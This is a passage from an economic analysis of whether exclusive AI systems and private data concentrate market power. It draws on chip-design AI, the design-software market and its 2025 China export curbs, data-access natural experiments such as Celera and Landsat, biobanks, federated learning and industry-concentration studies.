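Cheng and colleagues also compared finished layouts of three designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. Simulated annealing had the best score in six of the nine cases and AlphaChip in three, although AlphaChip often beat annealing on timing. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases involving the larger designs. Cadence's software prepared the inputs and measured the finished layouts, which may have biased the results in favour of Cadence's own placement program.

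The dispute is hard to settle because Google's best evidence comes from TPU designs that outsiders can't examine. Goldie and colleagues know of no open designs for the most advanced manufacturing processes. They also say that standard software licences prohibit public comparisons with commercial programs, although Cadence has since let researchers publish more of their methods. Both sides could be right, because a system trained on old TPU blocks may be excellent at placing new ones but mediocre at placing anything else. Google could test this by giving independent researchers some recent TPU blocks.

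AlphaChip is therefore weak evidence that a specialist system can give its owner a large lead. Google has released much of the code and a pre-trained model, and a rival with a Cadence licence may do just as well. Google's exclusive advantage is its collection of past layouts to train the system on. The cost of computing is unlikely to keep rivals out. Cheng and colleagues' figures imply that one of the larger designs cost about $2,100 with AlphaChip and $36 with annealing, both trivial amounts for a company developing an advanced chip.

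### AlphaEvolve, Nvidia and new firms

Google's more recent work on chip design uses general AI. AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, uses the company's Gemini language models to write programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system is now regularly used to design the next generation of TPUs, which includes one of its circuits. In two days, it also found better rules for managing a cache, a small store of frequently used data, a task that had previously taken people months. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to other companies, including the chip-making start-up Substrate, so it isn't exclusive. Researchers have also published similar methods, such as the evolutionary search for circuit code in *EvolVE* (2026).

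Nvidia has kept more of its tools in-house. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2022 that one of them, NVCell, could lay out 92 per cent of a library of basic circuit components without errors. This took a few days on a couple of graphics chips, compared with most of a year for about ten people. Another Nvidia system designed arithmetic circuits, and the company's Hopper chips contain nearly 13,000 copies of them. Nvidia also trained a language model, ChipNeMo, on its internal documents and code to answer engineers' questions and write scripts. These tools save skilled labour, but Nvidia's overall profits don't show how much the tools are worth.

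Investors are funding many possible competitors. Goldie and Mirhoseini left to found Ricursive Intelligence, which raised 300 million dollars in January 2026 at a valuation of 4 billion dollars, according to its lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2026). Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* reports that the company had fewer than ten employees at the time. Nvidia's venture arm was among the investors. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* says the company spent 32 million dollars to develop a general language model that anyone can download. The company does not share the version that powers its chip-design platform.

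ChipAgents, which builds AI agents to design and check chips, has raised about $134 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*). Vinci, which uses AI to simulate heat and other physics in chips, raised $250 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Chip simulation startup Vinci raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation*). Well-funded entrants like these make it less likely that one owner will control AI for chip design, although a large chip maker could buy the best of them.

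### The loop between chips and AI

Better chips can train better AI, which can design better chips. Ricursive wants to speed up this loop. In DAC's *Ricursive*, the company describes its work as "recursively accelerating the path to artificial superintelligence". Some people worry that a company with both the best AI and the best chips could get further and further ahead of everyone else.

Whether the loop takes off depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose AI makes chips x per cent more efficient, and each 1 per cent of extra efficiency leads to a further m per cent in the next generation. The total improvement is approximately

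x + xm + xm² + … = x / (1 − m)

if m is below 1. When x is 1 per cent, the total is 1.1 per cent if m is 0.1, and 10 per cent if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the improvements stop shrinking and the loop can sustain itself.

The reported gains suggest that m is small. Google said in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made an important part of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. If every doubling of computing power let AI find another saving of that size, an extra 1 per cent of computing power would yield only about a further 0.014 per cent, so m would be 0.014. For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling would have to lead to a design that doubled computing power again.

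Layout improvements also bring smaller improvements in the finished chip. On one design in Cheng and colleagues' tests, the layout from Cadence's program had 34 per cent less wire than AlphaChip's but used only 5 per cent less power. Most of a chip's power evidently goes to things that better placement doesn't change.

Larger gains are possible. James (2026), in *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*, writes that engineers expect the chip to process 6 to 10 times as much text per watt as Google's latest TPUs. Google would achieve this by building part of Gemini's structure into the silicon. But Google can't repeat this change, and the chip could become less useful if the structure of Google's models changed. The target date is 2028, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google Frozen chip*.

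Designing a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months, according to *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, a post by Sequoia Capital, an investor in Ricursive. The factory then needs months to make the chips, and the owner has to test and install them. If design takes 24 months and everything else takes 12, cutting design to one month shortens the cycle from 36 months to 13, and even instant design would leave a 12-month cycle.

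Faster chip design could make a great difference. If each cycle doubled efficiency, six years would bring a fourfold improvement with three-year cycles and a 46-fold one with 13-month cycles. In practice, each shorter cycle would probably bring a smaller gain, because part of the improvement comes from new manufacturing processes, which factories introduce only every two or three years. Companies also already work on several chips at once. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Vahdat (2026) counts four new Google TPU systems in a single year. Faster design would help Google match its chips to its latest models, but wouldn't necessarily give it many more generations of chips. A loop in which AI improves its own training code could run much faster, because code doesn't have to be manufactured.

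Cheaper design could reduce concentration, because it would save more per chip for companies that make fewer chips. Sequoia Capital estimates that designing a chip for the 3-nanometre process costs 600 to 650 million dollars, 50 to 70 per cent of it for labour. Halving a 600-million-dollar design cost would save 300 dollars a chip for a company that makes a million chips, and 30,000 dollars a chip for one that makes 10,000. Architect Labs, which raised 24 million dollars, hopes to bring custom chips to more companies and compete with Broadcom and Marvell (Dina, 2026, *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*). But more designers would compete for the same factories, so much of the profit could go to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Its factories are, in Teece's terms, a scarce complementary asset.

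### The market for design software

Synopsys had about 31 per cent of the world market for chip-design software in 2024, Cadence 30 per cent and Siemens 13 per cent, according to the research firm TrendForce. These three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,030, above the US threshold for high concentration.

The leading suppliers of chip-design software have added AI to their products. Synopsys's DSO.ai automatically searches for good settings for the company's layout software. Synopsys said in 2023 that customers had more than tripled their productivity and cut their chips' power use by up to 25 per cent. In 2021 Cadence claimed that its own system, Cerebrus, raised productivity up to tenfold and improved chips' power, speed and area by up to 20 per cent. The suppliers chose which results to publish, and "up to" describes the best case, so typical gains are probably much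 smaller. Competing chip makers can all buy these tools, so none gains a lasting lead from them, but all may become more dependent on the suppliers.

Switching suppliers of chip design software is risky. Factories approve particular software for each manufacturing process, and engineers build up years of scripts and experience with it. Suppose a cheaper program saves a chip maker 5 million dollars but raises the chance of a 200-million-dollar design failure by five percentage points. The expected loss rises by 10 million dollars, twice the saving. AI agents might make switching easier by rewriting the scripts, but customers would still have to trust the new program's checks. AlphaChip relied on commercial software for the steps before and after placement, so a company with a better specialist model may still need a licence from one of the three suppliers.

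### The restriction on sales to China

In May 2025 the US government used this dependence against China. The Commerce Department restricted exports of design software to Chinese customers in letters sent to Siemens on 23 May and Synopsys on 29 May. Cadence said it would need a licence for such sales, according to Wccftech's *Trump Administration Removes Chip Design Software Restrictions On China*. The restrictions also covered technology, and the suppliers halted or severely limited their business with Chinese customers. Installed software didn't necessarily stop working, but without updates and support, customers would have found it increasingly difficult to design for new manufacturing processes.

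The government lifted the restrictions on 2 July, 40 days after the letter to Siemens. Hemmelgarn (2025) announced the next day that Siemens had restored full access, while Synopsys (2025) was still working to do so. Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China* describes the decision as part of a deal in which China eased its own restrictions on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, thought the ban had looked more like a negotiating tactic than a lasting policy, because keeping it would have been disproportionately disruptive.

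The episode is direct evidence that refusing access can give influence, but a government used that influence, not an owner. The three suppliers together had more than 70 per cent of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). If only one had refused to sell, many customers could have turned to the other two. The US government could stop all three from selling at once, including German-owned Siemens, whose chip-design business is based in the US. China's control of rare earths limited what the US could gain, because China could also withhold something the US needed.

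The owners also lost business. China accounted for about 16 per cent of Synopsys's annual revenue and 12 per cent of Cadence's. Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts in May. In September it gave the restrictions as one of several reasons for poor results, and its shares fell by more than a third in a day. The restrictions probably had little effect on Chinese chips, because they lasted only 40 days and a chip takes much longer to design. A ban lasting several years would be a much better test of how far China depends on this software. Most of the restricted software was conventional, so the episode also can't show how much more customers would depend on a superhuman AI system.

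The ban gave Chinese chip makers a reason to support domestic suppliers, even if those suppliers' tools are worse. The largest supplier, Empyrean, had revenue of about 1.2 billion yuan (170 million dollars) in 2024, roughly 3 per cent of Synopsys's. It is strongest in software for displays and analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals. In July 2025 it abandoned a plan to buy another Chinese supplier, Xpeedic, whose tools would have widened its range. That October another company, Qiyunfang, launched software for drawing circuits and designing circuit boards, which is much easier than laying out an advanced chip.

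Chinese suppliers have trouble catching up at the leading edge because adapting their software to each new process requires detailed data from the most advanced factories, most of which are outside China. President Trump renewed the threat of restrictions in October 2025, when he announced controls on "all critical software", but he dropped the plan after a trade truce. Chinese customers therefore have access to the leading tools again, but they can't count on keeping it.

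## Natural experiments on access to scientific data

A rival that lacks data can't make up for the gap with better programming, just as Chinese suppliers of chip-design software can't. The rival has to buy the measurements or repeat them, so data can be a stronger barrier than a model.

Economists have studied several events that suddenly opened or closed access to scientific data and materials. None involved an AI model, but they show how much exclusive access reduces research and who enters the field when access opens.

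### The cost of rebuilding the Protein Data Bank

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists have deposited the measured shapes of proteins since 1971. Macinchem's *PDB reaches a quarter of a million structures* counted 250,741 structures in 2026. Scientists added more than 20,000 of them in 2025, according to CSA Trust's *Milestone* (2026). Timmerman Report's *Harell Data Debuts With $15M To Change Incentives* (2026) notes that the scientists who contributed received no payment when the archive proved so useful for AI. Harell Data, a start-up, aims to change the incentives for supplying such data.

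*Impact*, from the archive's US operator, RCSB PDB, estimates that replacing the archive's contents would cost more than 20 billion dollars, or 100,000 dollars for each of more than 200,000 structures. At the same average, replacing the present collection would cost 25 billion dollars, about 30,000 times the estimated cost of OpenDDE's training run. The average is uncertain. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* used a figure of about 70,000 dollars per structure when the archive held nearly 90,000 structures, and estimated that redoing them all would cost 1 to 10 billion dollars. Storing a structure permanently costs about 1 per cent as much as determining it, according to *Structural biology data archiving*.

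A rival wouldn't need the whole archive, however. In 2024 Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues reported that OpenFold came close to its full accuracy after training on 10,000 protein chains, about 8 per cent of the usual set. At 100,000 dollars each, 10,000 structures would cost 1 billion dollars, which a large drug company could afford. OpenFold also relied on public databases of protein sequences, and predicting how unfamiliar drugs bind probably requires many more structures. Still, a rival could build a useful model for far less than it would cost to replace the whole archive.

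### Genes that Celera sequenced first

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and required its laboratories to post new sequences online within 24 hours. The private company Celera began its own sequencing in 1999 and released a draft genome in 2001. Until the public project had sequenced the same genes, drug companies paid Celera 5 to 15 million dollars a year for access to its data, although everyone knew that all the genes would be public by 2003. Academics could use the data for free in non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data needed a licence.

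*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010; revised version published 2013) followed 27,882 genes, of which Celera had held 1,682 exclusively. By 2009 the average Celera gene had 1.2 publications, compared with 2.1 for other genes first sequenced in 2001. About 3 per cent of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others.

That comparison exaggerates the harm, because the public project had sequenced many medically important genes first and left Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore also compared each gene before and after it became public. A gene had 0.11 fewer publications a year while Celera held it exclusively, and was 8.3 percentage points less likely to have a known link to a disease or other trait.

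The third test is the most convincing. It compares the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier research on a gene didn't predict which group it would fall into, so the extra year of exclusivity was close to random. The two groups soon attracted similar numbers of new papers each year, but knowledge about the second group remained about a year behind. Across the tests, Williams estimates that exclusivity reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

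Companies that expected to negotiate a licence with Celera only after developing a product had reason not to start. If a company spent 10 million dollars developing a test that earned 15 million, and then had to give Celera half of that 15 million, it would lose 2.5 million. A deal made in advance would avoid this, but Celera's customers usually negotiated afterwards.

The study leaves out the sequencing that exclusivity may have encouraged. Celera might not have sequenced anything without the prospect of selling access, and its entry pushed the public project to bring its target forward from 2005 to 2003. Celera held 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two, or roughly 2,300 gene-years. If a gene lost one year of research for each year of exclusivity, the race would have made up for the loss by bringing all 27,882 genes forward by about one month. The true break-even point is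 somewhat more than a month, because the public project had already sequenced many genes before Celera started, but it is probably still a matter of months.

Williams's results suggest that a government or charity could have paid Celera a fixed sum to release the data, which would have kept Celera's incentive and avoided the lost research. Williams doesn't conclude that Celera did more harm than good.

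Patents on genes seem to have done less damage than Celera's contracts. In 2019 Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that patents had no important effect on later research. This may be because a patent makes the gene's sequence public, so researchers can at least study it. An exclusive AI system is more restrictive than either arrangement, because outsiders can't see the model or the data behind it.

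The effect of patents also depends on who holds them. In 2015 Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman studied US patent cases, which the appeals court assigns to judges at random. When judges struck down a patent, later patents cited the invention about 50 per cent more often. Most of the increase came from small companies building on large companies' inventions, so exclusivity had been protecting large companies in particular.

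### Opening access to engineered mice

Cancer researchers and geneticists use mice with specific genetic changes. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of making them, called Cre-lox and Onco. Academics had to buy costly licences and report to DuPont every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). In 1998 and 1999 DuPont agreed with the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, to let academics use the mice after filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee.

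The agreements didn't cover mice made by a third method, known as knock-out, which were already easy to obtain. Researchers could therefore use a *difference-in-differences* comparison:

effect = (change for affected mice) − (change for unaffected mice)

This removes the effect of anything that changed research on all the mice at once, such as growing interest in genetics. It works only if research on the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

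*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), an early version of the study, linked 2,171 mice to the papers that first described them and counted later citations to those papers. After the agreements, annual citations for the affected mice were 30 per cent higher than the comparison implied they would otherwise have been. A mouse that would have had 12 citations a year got about 16. The effect grew from 22 per cent in the first three years to 43 per cent later, so the increase did not come merely from researchers who had postponed projects until access improved.

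Newcomers accounted for most of the increase. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited a given mouse rose by 38 per cent, while those by previous users rose by a statistically insignificant 13 per cent. New keywords attached to the citing papers rose by 26 per cent, and old keywords didn't increase. Easier access thus led to new kinds of research as well as more of the existing kind.

The comparison is credible because the timing of the agreements surprised researchers and citations to the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. But only 130 of the 2,171 mice were affected, and 28 of those were Cre-lox mice. Citations are also an imperfect measure of use. Almost all the later papers had an author at a public institution, so the study can't show whether companies gained too.

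In the published version of their study, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) found no sign that openness reduced the incentive to make new mice. But academics make such mice largely for their own research and for recognition, so the result doesn't show that a company would have paid to develop the original technology if it had expected to give it away.

### Cheaper satellite images

Landsat, a series of US satellites, has photographed the Earth since 1972. From 1985 to 1995 a private operator charged 4,400 dollars an image and prohibited buyers from sharing them. The government then took the programme back, cut the price to 2,500 dollars and let scientists share images freely. A study that needed six images would have cost 26,400 dollars before the change and 15,000 after it. Five laboratories sharing those images would have paid 3,000 dollars each.

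Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, examined about 24,000 publications that used Landsat satellite images. Clouds and technical faults had left some parts of the world with many good images and others with few. They expected cheaper access to help research on the well-covered areas more, so they used the poorly covered areas as a comparison. Publications about the well-covered areas increased threefold relative to the comparison areas, and highly cited ones increased sixfold, although the latter started from only about two per thousand areas a year.

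Much of the growth came from scientists at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries. Newcomers to Landsat research studied 3,982 places that no earlier Landsat paper had covered, while established users added 1,965. Newcomers often studied places closer to home. One group in China used the images to study the spread of a disease carried by freshwater snails, a topic Western scientists might have ignored.

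The estimates of total output are better evidence of cause and effect than the figures on who published, because China and other countries were expanding their research anyway. The overall results hold up without the Chinese areas. The price cut and the right to share also came at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered more. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* reports that downloads rose substantially after the government made the images free in 2008.

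Opening the data also seems to have reduced market concentration. In a separate 2022 study, Nagaraj found that Landsat maps nearly doubled the rate of major gold discoveries in newly mapped regions and raised new entrants' share of them from about 10 to 25 per cent. Established mining companies had their own surveys and contacts, so a public map was worth more to their smaller rivals.

Neither Landsat study tests whether exclusivity encourages private investment, because the government had already paid for the satellites. Companies that sell images to investors launch their own satellites, and fewer might do so if they had to publish the images.

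### Who controls biological data in 2026

The largest collections used in drug research now range from almost public to completely private.

| Collection | Size | Who can use it | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank protein project | 300,000 blood samples, up to 5,400 proteins each | 14 paying companies, then approved researchers | Nine months of exclusive access for the companies |
| Regeneron Genetics Center | Protein-coding DNA of nearly 3 million people by 2025 | Regeneron and its research partners | Public can see how common each variant is in about 1 million of them |
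| Amgen's deCODE | Data on nearly 3 million people by 2024 | Amgen and its research partners | Publishes results but not individual records |
| AI Structural Biology consortium | Several thousand protein structures from each member | Member drug companies | Data stay with each company; members share the model |
| Lilly TuneLab | Data on hundreds of thousands of molecules | Selected biotechnology companies | Free models in return for training on the user's data |
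| Basecamp Research | Nearly 10 billion biological sequences | Basecamp and its partners | Royalties for places that supply samples |

UK Biobank holds health records and biological samples from half a million British volunteers. It often lets companies pay for new measurements and use them first. An early protein project had ten corporate sponsors and about 53,000 participants, according to UK Biobank. Drug Discovery News' *Plasma protein partnership* reports that the sponsors had nine months of exclusive access. Researchers used the data to find more than 14,000 links between common genetic variants and protein levels, over 80 per cent of them previously unknown.

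According to UK Biobank, the current project has the same exclusive period, and its sponsors include Isomorphic Labs, Regeneron and Amgen. Approved researchers are due to receive the data in stages between 2026 and 2027. The Independent puts the sponsors' total contribution at tens of millions of pounds. Even £70 million, split equally, would be £5 million per sponsor, so the price excludes universities but few large companies.

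Nine months is much shorter than Celera's two years, but in that time a company could still identify a promising protein and file a patent. Williams's results suggest that even brief exclusivity can have lasting effects. But UK Biobank might not have had the money to measure these proteins at all. If the companies brought the measurements forward by more than nine months, other researchers also get them sooner.

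This arrangement is becoming common. AbbVie, Alnylam, AstraZeneca and Pfizer joined Regeneron to read the volunteers' DNA, according to Citeline's *Pharma Companies Get On Board With Regeneron To Speed Biobank Sequencing*. In October 2026, UK Biobank started an immune-system project with IMU Biosciences and other companies, using 80,000 samples. Approved researchers will receive the data over time, according to pharmaphorum's *UK Biobank partners with industry on 'most detailed' immune map* (2026).

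Medical data can't be as open as protein structures, because it could identify people. In April 2026 UK Biobank found its volunteers' data for sale on a Chinese website owned by Alibaba. The sellers had obtained data that UK Biobank had made available to three academic institutions. UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* says that Alibaba removed the listings, apparently before anyone bought the data. UK Biobank suspended access to its platform and introduced tighter controls (Digital Health, *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*, 2026). Such breaches give owners a legitimate reason to restrict data, even when the restriction also protects a commercial advantage.

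### Regeneron's and Amgen's genetic collections

Companies collect genetic data mainly to find proteins worth targeting with drugs. If people born with a broken copy of a gene are healthier than average, a drug that blocks the corresponding protein may help others. In 2021 Regeneron and its partners found that people with a broken copy of the gene GPR75 had 54 per cent lower odds of obesity. Only about 4 in 10,000 people had such a variant, so a collection of 10,000 people would be too small to detect the effect. The study covered roughly 640,000 people, who should have included about 250 with a variant.

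Dataset size therefore matters more here than for OpenFold, because rare variants appear only in very large collections. But Regeneron's study included UK Biobank volunteers, so its success doesn't show how useful the private records were on their own.

Genetic evidence appears valuable in drug development. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs whose target had genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from clinical trials to approval as drugs without it. Much of the evidence they used was public. A private collection of genetic data gives its owner an advantage only for targets that public collections miss or do not yet cover.

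Amgen bought the Icelandic company deCODE for 415 million dollars in 2012. More than half of Iceland's adults have taken part in deCODE's research, and detailed family records make rare genetic variants easier to trace. A competitor would have to ask the same people again to assemble the same collection.

Genetic data can also be bought cheaply. When the consumer testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, Regeneron offered 256 million dollars for it. A non-profit organisation led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, won with 305 million, or roughly 20 dollars for each of the company's approximately 15 million customers. Other buyers could have afforded that, but most of 23andMe's data covered only selected points in the genome and lacked detailed medical records.

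### Training a shared model without sharing data

*Federated learning* lets several drug companies train one model on their unpublished protein structures without showing them to one another. Each company trains a copy on its own computers and returns only the changed parameters, the numbers that determine the model's predictions. In the simplest version, a coordinator then averages them:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

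Here w₁ is the first company's value for a parameter and n₁ is the number of examples it used. If one company has 3,000 structures and gets 0.8, and another has 1,000 and gets 0.4, the weighted average is 0.7. The coordinator sends the average back, and the companies repeat the process many times. Parameters can reveal something about the data, so companies often add encryption that lets the coordinator see only the total.

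The AI Structural Biology consortium uses federated learning to adapt OpenFold3 to drug design. Its members include AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex, and the Berlin company Apheris runs the system. OpenFold3 is open to everyone, but only members can use the adapted version. The consortium spreads capability among large companies that would otherwise compete alone, but a start-up with no structures to contribute may fall further behind.

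An earlier project, MELLODDY, gives some idea of how much such companies gain. From 2019 to 2022, ten drug makers trained shared models on 2.6 billion private measurements of more than 21 million molecules. The shared models were about 4 per cent better than a company's own at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and could make confident predictions for about 10 per cent more of them. These modest gains may understate the benefit for a small company, since all ten participants already had large collections of data.

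In September 2025, Lilly launched TuneLab, which gives smaller companies access to models that predict properties such as how the body will process a molecule and whether it will be toxic. Lilly says the data behind the models cost more than 1 billion dollars to produce. Companies use the models for free and in exchange let them learn from the companies' own data, which stay with the companies. Lilly gave no accuracy figures in its launch announcement, so the size of the benefit is unclear. If the models improve, smaller companies will have a tool they couldn't have built themselves, and Lilly will have models that learn from more data as more companies join.

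Basecamp Research, a London company, collects DNA from soil, water and other natural samples. In January 2026 it announced EDEN, a model trained on 9.7 trillion letters of DNA, and said that 97 per cent of the EDEN-designed antibacterial molecules it tested had worked in the laboratory. The non-profit Arc Institute led the development of Evo 2, an open model trained on a similar amount of mostly public DNA, about 9.3 trillion letters. Any advantage from Basecamp's data would therefore have to come from the variety of its samples. Measuring that advantage would require training the same model on each collection and testing both versions on the same tasks.

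### Weather forecasting with public records

In weather forecasting, several institutions reached similar skill within a few years because they could all train models on the same records. The main dataset, ERA5, is an hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which is supported by 35 countries, produces ERA5 and lets anyone download it.

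Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from 39 years of ERA5. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then feeds each prediction back in as input, reaching a ten-day forecast in 40 steps. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips. At an assumed 3 dollars per chip-hour, that would cost about 65,000 dollars, not counting salaries and earlier experiments.

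| Model | Institution | Date | Reported result against ECMWF's physics-based forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | July 2023 | 11% smaller error in a standard five-day pressure forecast |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | November 2023 | More accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures |
| AIFS | ECMWF | In regular use since February 2025 | Up to 20% more accurate on some measures |
| Aurora | Microsoft | May 2025 | More accurate on 92% of measures in a high-resolution test |

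The measures differ, so readers can't use the table to rank the models. But no institution kept a long head start. Huawei and DeepMind posted their first papers seven weeks apart, and both let others download their models. In December 2025 the US weather service began using a forecasting system adapted from DeepMind's GraphCast. So a public agency can adopt a company's specialist system when the company publishes it.

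Google has since become less open. When it introduced WeatherNext 2 in November 2025, it released forecasts and offered access through its cloud service, but did not publish the model for download. Competitors can still train their own models on ERA5, so withholding the model should protect Google less than it protects Isomorphic, whose model may depend on private measurements.

All these models also need data on today's weather to predict tomorrow's. Public agencies supply most of this data from satellites, balloons and ground stations, and governments have long agreed to exchange it. Drug companies have no comparable reason to share, because a measurement of one company's molecule can directly help a competitor.

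### Private forecasts in energy trading

Suppose an energy trader's weather model predicts 500 megawatts less wind power than the market expects for four hours tomorrow. The trader buys 2,000 megawatt-hours at 80 euros each and, if the forecast is right, sells them for 90 when the shortage appears, making 20,000 euros. Buying ten times as much might immediately push the price up to 90 and leave no profit.

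Traders pay for better forecasts. Ken Griffin's hedge fund, Citadel, employs its own weather scientists and reportedly made about 8 billion dollars from commodities in 2022. But energy prices swung sharply that year after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the leading AI weather models had barely appeared, so the profit is weak evidence of what an exclusive AI forecast is worth.

Jua, a Swiss company that sells forecasts to energy traders, reported in 2025 that its EPT-2 model beat Aurora and ECMWF's main forecast on wind, temperature and sunlight. Jua ran the comparison and has a commercial interest in the result. It sells to many customers, so its forecasts aren't exclusive.

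Speed may matter more than accuracy. An AI model can produce a ten-day forecast in minutes once the starting conditions are available, while a conventional forecast takes a supercomputer much longer. In October 2025 ECMWF made all its real-time forecasts free to use, but it still charges for fast delivery. Large trading firms can easily afford the fee, so it mainly disadvantages small traders.

Private measurements could give a company a more durable advantage than training another model on the public ERA5 dataset. WindBorne Systems, a US company, flies balloons that stay up for days and collect readings over oceans, where ordinary weather balloons are rare. It uses the readings in its own AI forecasts but also sells them to the US weather service, whose forecasts are public, so competitors get part of the benefit.

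## Statistical studies of software, AI and concentration across industries

The firms described so far are exceptional, so they can't show what usually happens when a company has better private software than its rivals. Statistics on whole industries are more useful for that, and economists use them to check whether concentration rose faster in industries where firms invested more in software or AI.

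### Software that firms build for themselves

The economist James Bessen reports in *Unlocking Frontier Technology* (2021) that US firms spent $234 billion in 2019 on custom software and software for their own use. That is nearly as much as they invested in industrial equipment other than computers. Bessen warns against attributing this spending to Big Tech, since only about 4 per cent of software developers work in industries such as software publishing and internet search.

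Private software favours large firms because most of its cost is fixed. Suppose an inventory system costs 100 million dollars a year and lowers a retailer's other costs by 1 per cent. A chain with other costs of 50 billion dollars would save 500 million, but one with other costs of 5 billion would save only 50 million, which is less than the system costs.

In *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2020), Bessen tested whether such software raises concentration. He measured an industry's use of the software by the share of its workers who develop software, leaving out industries that sell software, and compared this with the sales share of the top four firms. A simple correlation would be weak evidence that the software raises concentration, because large firms can afford more developers, so concentration could instead lead to more software.

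Bessen therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects investment in software but should have no other connection with concentration. He chose the share of an industry's jobs that were sedentary around 1980. Computers spread first in desk work, and later changes in concentration can't have affected that share. On these estimates, private software accounts for most of the growth in concentration, and the top four firms in each industry benefit disproportionately.

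Banking and other desk-based industries also went through deregulation and waves of mergers after 1980, so the instrument could attribute the effects of those changes to software. But in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang reached a similar conclusion with census data on individual firms. They found that investment in information technology increased firms' sales more than their employment.

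A factor that explains most of the increase in concentration still had a small effect if the increase was small. ITIF, a think tank that technology companies help to fund, calculates that the average share of the top four firms rose by only 1 percentage point from 2002 to 2017 (ITIF 2021). Industries that were highly concentrated in 2002 tended to become less so, and ITIF found no relationship between concentration and profitability.

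Concentration also began rising long before firms wrote software. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2022) found that it rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and that these industries' output also grew faster. In the published version, the largest 1 per cent of US corporations held 97 per cent of corporate assets, up from 70 per cent in the early 1930s. Software may be just the latest large investment that pays off best for large firms.

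The evidence above doesn't show how long leading firms stay ahead. In a 2020 study, Bessen and three colleagues found that leading firms had become less likely to lose their rank since about 2000, and linked this change to investment in software and other intangible assets. This finding is better evidence of lasting concentration than a rise in the top four firms' share.

### AI staff and the growth of large firms

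Bessen's measure covers all kinds of software. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) measured firms' investment in AI specifically, based on the workers they employ. They used 180 million job advertisements to find which skills employers ask for alongside machine learning, computer vision and language processing. They then searched the job histories of 535 million people for the most AI-related skills, and calculated the share of AI workers at US listed companies outside the technology sector.

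From 2010 to 2018, an increase of one standard deviation in that share (a typical difference between firms) was associated with 19.5 per cent higher sales (a little over 2 per cent a year), 18.1 per cent higher employment and 22.3 per cent higher market value. The extra growth appeared two to three years after the investment.

Babina and colleagues found no sign that the investing firms had been growing faster beforehand, as they might have been if success had given them more money to hire AI specialists. They also used firms' recruiting links to universities with strong AI research as an instrument. These links dated from before 2010, when few companies had any commercial use for AI. Once those universities began producing more AI graduates, firms with existing links could hire them more easily, and AI investment that came from this advantage also predicted faster growth.

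The growth came from new products. Firms that invested in AI registered more trademarks and product patents, but their sales per worker didn't rise and their operating costs grew along with their sales. The link between AI investment and growth was much stronger among firms that were already large, as one would expect if AI works best for firms with a lot of data.

Across 275 industries, the same typical difference in AI investment was associated with a rise of 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points in the top firm's share of listed companies' sales, and of 120 to 180 points in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Total sales in these industries also rose by about 17 per cent, so the leader gained share without its rivals' combined sales shrinking. For example, suppose the leader starts with 30 billion dollars of an industry's 100 billion in sales. If total sales rise to 117 billion and the leader's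 share rises to 31.4 per cent, the leader's sales grow by 22 per cent and its rivals' combined sales grow by 15 per cent.

These industry results are weaker evidence of causation than the firm results, because the university instrument covers only the firms. Babina and colleagues caution that industries that invested in AI may have differed in other ways. They also found a significant rise in the top four firms' share using census figures for 2012 to 2017, which include private companies.

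### Efficient firms as the rival explanation

A more concentrated industry can be good for its customers. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) argue that business has moved to the most productive firms, for example because customers can now compare prices online or buy from abroad. They studied 676 US industries between 1982 and 2012 and found that concentration rose in most of the private sector.

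Their main interest is why workers receive a smaller share of national income. In their model, the share of a firm's output that goes to its workers is

labour share = α / m

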